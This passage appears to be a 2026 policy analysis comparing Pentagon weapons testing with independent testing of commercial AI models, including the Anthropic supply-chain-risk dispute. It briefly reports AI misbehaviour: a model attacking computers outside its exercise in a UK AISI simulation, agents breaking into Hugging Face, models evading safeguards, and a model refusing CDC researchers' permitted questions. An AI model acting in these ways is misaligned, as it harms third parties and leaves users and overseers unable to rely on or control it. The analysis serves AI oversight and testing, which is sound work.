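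GAO agrees with the critics that much testing is out of date. In December 2025, it recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test repeatedly as the design changes and get continuing advice from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. According to Warren's office, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August 2026.

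These reforms would move some testing earlier, when a fault affects fewer finished weapons, but they need experienced testers who can work with many programmes at once, and the testing office now has far fewer of them. The staff cut may also delay some of the weapons it was meant to speed up, because a programme on the traditional route still needs the Director's written approval before its operational test can start.

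## How a commercial model release differs from a military purchase

An AI developer can usually release a model without outside testing. Some of the defence rules would work well for AI models, but others depend on a powerful buyer, which a commercial release doesn't have.

The table compares a major weapon bought through the traditional route with a commercial model that the developer runs on its own servers. The last two columns show how each difference affects the need for independent testing and how easy that testing is.

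| Feature | Major weapon | Commercial model | Need for testing | Ease of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One buyer, who can refuse delivery | The seller | Higher | Harder |
| Purpose | Written requirements | Almost any use | Higher | Harder |
| Access for testers | A legal condition of full production | Mostly voluntary | The same | Harder |
| Money | Public | Mostly private | Higher if the developer picks and pays the tester | Harder to fund independently |
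| New versions | Every few years | Every few weeks or months | More frequent | Harder |
| Production | Gradual | Instant copying | Higher before release | Easier |
| Users | Trained troops | Anyone | Higher | Harder |
| Repairs | Physical retrofit | Remote update | Lower | Mixed, because each update needs a new test |
| Threat | Known adversaries | Misuse by customers | Higher | Easier to imitate, harder to predict |
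| Who gets hurt | Mainly the buyer's own forces | Often third parties | Higher | Little difference |

### A seller without a powerful buyer

The Pentagon is the main customer for most of the weapons it orders. It suffers if a weapon fails, and it can refuse delivery, as it did for a year with new F-35s.

A commercial model can have hundreds of millions of users, none of whom can inspect it before release or hurt the developer much by leaving. They would all benefit from a good test, but each would rather someone else paid for it. Outside testing is more valuable for commercial models than in defence because an independent tester can inspect the model on the users' behalf. It is also harder to arrange, because no single customer is important enough to insist on it.

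A powerful buyer does not guarantee an honest test. The officials who run a weapons programme want it to succeed, so Congress assigned someone else to judge the tests. A commercial model release has a seller and often a tester, but no one in the buyer's position who can act on the tester's findings.

The lack of a legal requirement to complete testing before release affects how much testing happens and whether the developer has to wait for the results. It doesn't change how much testing a model needs, because it doesn't make the model more dangerous.

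Who sets the testing budget matters more than who pays for it. A weapons programme pays for its own operational tests, much as OpenAI pays many of its outside testers, and both have a reason to economise. But the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has to approve a weapon's test funding in writing, while an AI developer can spend as little as it likes on testing.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

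A military service writes down what a weapon has to do, so a missile that falls short of its required range has failed. No one writes a comparable set of requirements for a general-purpose model. People use the same model for essays, medical questions and computer code, and OpenAI fully realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice only after an update had gone wrong. With so many uses, developers and testers are both more likely to miss something.

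One way around this is to write requirements for what a model must not do. Suppose a rule allowed a model to attack computers outside its exercise in at most 1 of every 1,000 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs of UK AISI's simulation when the instructions didn't mention internet access, so it would clearly fail. With more explicit instructions, it attacked outside computers in 2 of 500 runs. A model with exactly the permitted rate would do so in at least 2 of 500 runs about 9% of the time, so testers would want more runs before failing Astra on that version. The rule would also have to specify the instructions, since their wording made such a difference.

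Soldiers are trained to use their weapons, and their commander can tell them how to work around a known fault. A developer can't train everyone who uses its chatbot. Publishing a model's faults is still useful, but it protects users much less than a similar warning protects soldiers.

Weapons testers know roughly whom they are defending against, but imitating an enemy can be expensive, as the late simulators for the F-35 showed. Someone who wants to misuse a commercial model is often another customer. A tester can imitate that person much more cheaply, with an ordinary account and some patience, but will find it much harder to predict what millions of customers will try.

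The last row of the table is probably the best reason to spend public money on AI testing. A rifle that jams endangers the buyer's own soldiers, so the buyer has a strong reason to test it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was neither the developer nor a customer. Weapons also kill bystanders, but the buyer of a faulty weapon usually suffers more from the fault than the buyer of a faulty model does.

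### Copies, versions and repairs

Lockheed took 17 years to deliver nearly 1,000 F-35s, while a developer can give a model to millions of people on the day of release. A defect that testers miss in a model therefore reaches far more people before anyone notices it.

Copying also makes testing easier, because a tester can run a model thousands of times without using it up, which is impossible with a missile.

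The F-35's operational test took nearly five years. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about 28 in that time, so testers cannot give every version a defence-style trial. They need permanent access, a set of tests they can run at short notice, and a way to decide which versions to examine more closely.

Remote repair is the only feature in the table that clearly reduces the need for testing before release, but some need remains because a rollback can't undo earlier harm or reach downloaded copies of open-weight models.

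### Where the contrast is weaker than it looks

Military software already resembles a commercial model more than it does a fighter aircraft. The alternative route that Congress created in 2025 suits frequent updates but removes the Director's power to hold up a programme. Anyone who wants to copy defence practice for AI has to choose between this route and the standard one.

Some AI releases, such as Anthropic's early access to Mythos and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, also resemble low-rate production. But the developer normally decides when a staged release moves to the next stage, whereas a weapons programme cannot officially move to full production until an outsider has reported on the weapon.

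A law could require an independent report between the stages of a model's release. This would cause less delay than holding back the whole release, because some customers would already have the model. Testers would still need the version meant for the public.

The seller doesn't always decide alone whether to offer a model, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. But the government acted without an agreed standard for judging jailbreaks, so that kind of intervention is a poor substitute for a regular approval process.

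### Which defence practices carry over

A tester can be outside the programme's chain of command even without a powerful buyer, as UK AISI already is. It should also be hard to dismiss the tester for political reasons. In May 2026, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware, although some lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it. The government had fired CAISI's director that spring, and The Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, because of their dispute with the company. A law could at least require the president to explain such a dismissal to Congress, as is already required for the Pentagon's testing director.

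The military practice of reporting test results to a body that can act on them is harder to copy. Congress can refuse to fund a weapon after a bad report, but commercial models don't depend on its funding. The report would have to go to a regulator with the legal power to delay a release or restrict some uses. Without that power, a bad report could still embarrass the developer, but critical reports from independent testers can already do roughly that.

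Protected funds carry over well, because a compulsory pooled fund takes a law but no buyer.

Testing the version that customers will use is mostly a technical matter, and a developer could voluntarily make this possible by freezing the model and its safeguards long enough to test them. After launch, the developer could also let testers rerun a sample of their tests on the public service to check that customers are getting the same version the testers saw. Later updates would need at least a short check of the same kind.

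Other practices need a buyer's leverage. The Pentagon can refuse delivery, demand a different design, and insist on owning the raw test data. A law could give a regulator some of these powers over data and access. Large customers, such as banks and government departments, could also write them into contracts. But a bank would mainly test for errors the model makes in the bank's own work, and it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

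### Should defence research centres assess frontier models?

Under the proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon would designate the research centres that give a second opinion on the cyber tests in Executive Order 14409. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the federation names three candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
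- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The centres' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of developers. The federation compares the process to FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services.

The Pentagon's testing office already relies on the Institute for Defense Analyses to hold test data, but it lost access to the data for a time after the 2025 staff cut. Such centres may be independent of AI companies, but they depend heavily on the Pentagon, which also buys the companies' models.

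The Pentagon also commissioned MITRE to lead Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology. The panel's leaders include Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, and they work under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the Pentagon on 23 November to preserve the panel's records, after watchdog groups sued over its secrecy. A competitor could reasonably object to MITRE as its assessor, even though there is no evidence that MITRE would favour Grok. Anthropic would have particular reason to object, since Michael wrote the memo that the Pentagon used to justify excluding it.

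The federation admits that an extra assessor takes time and money, but thinks both are manageable. Time may be the tighter limit. The order allows 30 days, or about 21 working days. If the National Security Agency used the first ten for its own benchmark, the research centre would have 11 left to check the result. If they worked at the same time, both could use all 21, but they might have to share the model's limited capacity.

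The proposal would add an outside check on the National Security Agency's decisions, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to demand a model or extend the tests beyond cyber capabilities. It is worth trying for cyber tests, preferably with a centre that has no close ties to a developer's owner. The centre's findings would be harder for the agencies to ignore if they also went to the congressional intelligence or armed services committees.

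### What the Pentagon requires of the models it buys

The Pentagon also buys frontier models. In 2025 it announced contracts with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI products on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

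More than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, by the end of August, when it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that both have an accreditation called Impact Level 5, which lets them handle sensitive but unclassified information. This security certification doesn't show whether the models give good advice on planning or supplies.

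The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test a new version of Anthropic's Claude before the Pentagon starts using it, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They test its security, evaluate it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the evaluation. This account comes from Anthropic, but the government offered no evidence against it in the lawsuit.

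The Pentagon has a better arrangement than most commercial customers. It tests the model before use, and the model then stays the same until the Pentagon replaces it, so the results apply to the version in service. But the evaluators work for the Pentagon or for companies that supply the model to it, so the testing is closer to a weapons programme checking its own purchase than to the Director's independent review.

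In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract terms for language models to carry out an executive order on "unbiased AI". The terms cover truthfulness and ideological neutrality. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors may have to hand over documents about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, and must answer a written complaint about its output within 15 business days. These rights to information could help an independent tester, but the guidance is aimed at biased answers rather than dangerous capabilities.

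A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would go further, requiring companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million to report incidents such as the theft of model weights within 72 hours. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was serious. They would also have to tell the Pentagon about models that had evaded safeguards or acted without being asked, and confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Vincent describes the bill as using the Pentagon's purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress regulates the whole industry. Because the bill relies mainly on reporting, the Pentagon would learn more about problems the developers had found than about those they had missed.

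### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had one of the $200 million agreements. Its terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every AI contract.

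Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. Hegseth gave it until 27 February to drop them too. When it refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that could compromise military systems. He also said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

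Part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was factual, and a test might have helped settle it. A manufacturer usually wants to convince the Pentagon that its weapon works, and independent testers find out whether it does. Here, Anthropic said Claude wasn't good enough for a certain use, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use it that way anyway. The court's account of the negotiations describes emails and draft contract wording, but no test of how well Claude could do the job. A test could not have settled the surveillance question, which was mostly about law and values.

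The Pentagon also made little use of its own tests to explain its decision. Michael warned in his memo that Claude might "drift" or contain hidden biases. The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the official record didn't cover the Pentagon's ability to test each model before use, or why such tests would miss these problems. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in use.

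The demand for "all lawful uses" also removes one of the main differences between buying a weapon and releasing a commercial model. A missile has a written purpose, but the purpose of a model that the Pentagon can use for anything legal is much less definite, so testers face the same open-ended problem as with a public chatbot. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* reports that Google and OpenAI accept "any lawful government purpose". If the seller no longer rules out the uses it considers unsafe, the buyer needs more testing to find the model's limits itself.

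### Two courts and an open case

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the administration's views, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

But Hegseth had also relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and put lives at risk, even without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malice.

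The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. This was probably the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a problem that Anthropic and its partners later helped to fix. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the version for national security users. If this was the incident, the court relied partly on the behaviour of a different version from the one the Pentagon used, which is the same mistake as judging a release by an early checkpoint.

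The Pentagon's concern is still reasonable. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. Commanders need to know when a model will refuse, and realistic tests are a good way to find out. A contract that allows every lawful use doesn't guarantee that the model will cooperate, because its training can cause it to refuse.

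The exclusion remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. The prediction rests on limited evidence, three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

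### How much power the buyer had

The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately and gave itself six months. It kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". A buyer with several suppliers can therefore carry out a threat to leave, but it may take months.

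A buyer's leverage improves testing only if the buyer wants better tests. The Pentagon used its leverage to push for fewer restrictions, and there is no sign in the dispute that it asked for longer or more independent testing. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's own testing office in half less than a year earlier, so his department seems unlikely to impose strict tests on AI companies.

The Pentagon's purchases also give it limited influence over a company with so many other customers. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company was valued at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November. The order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic was a greater threat. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's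 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott. Without one, the Pentagon can decide which models its forces and contractors use for defence work, but it has little say over when a developer releases a model to everyone else.
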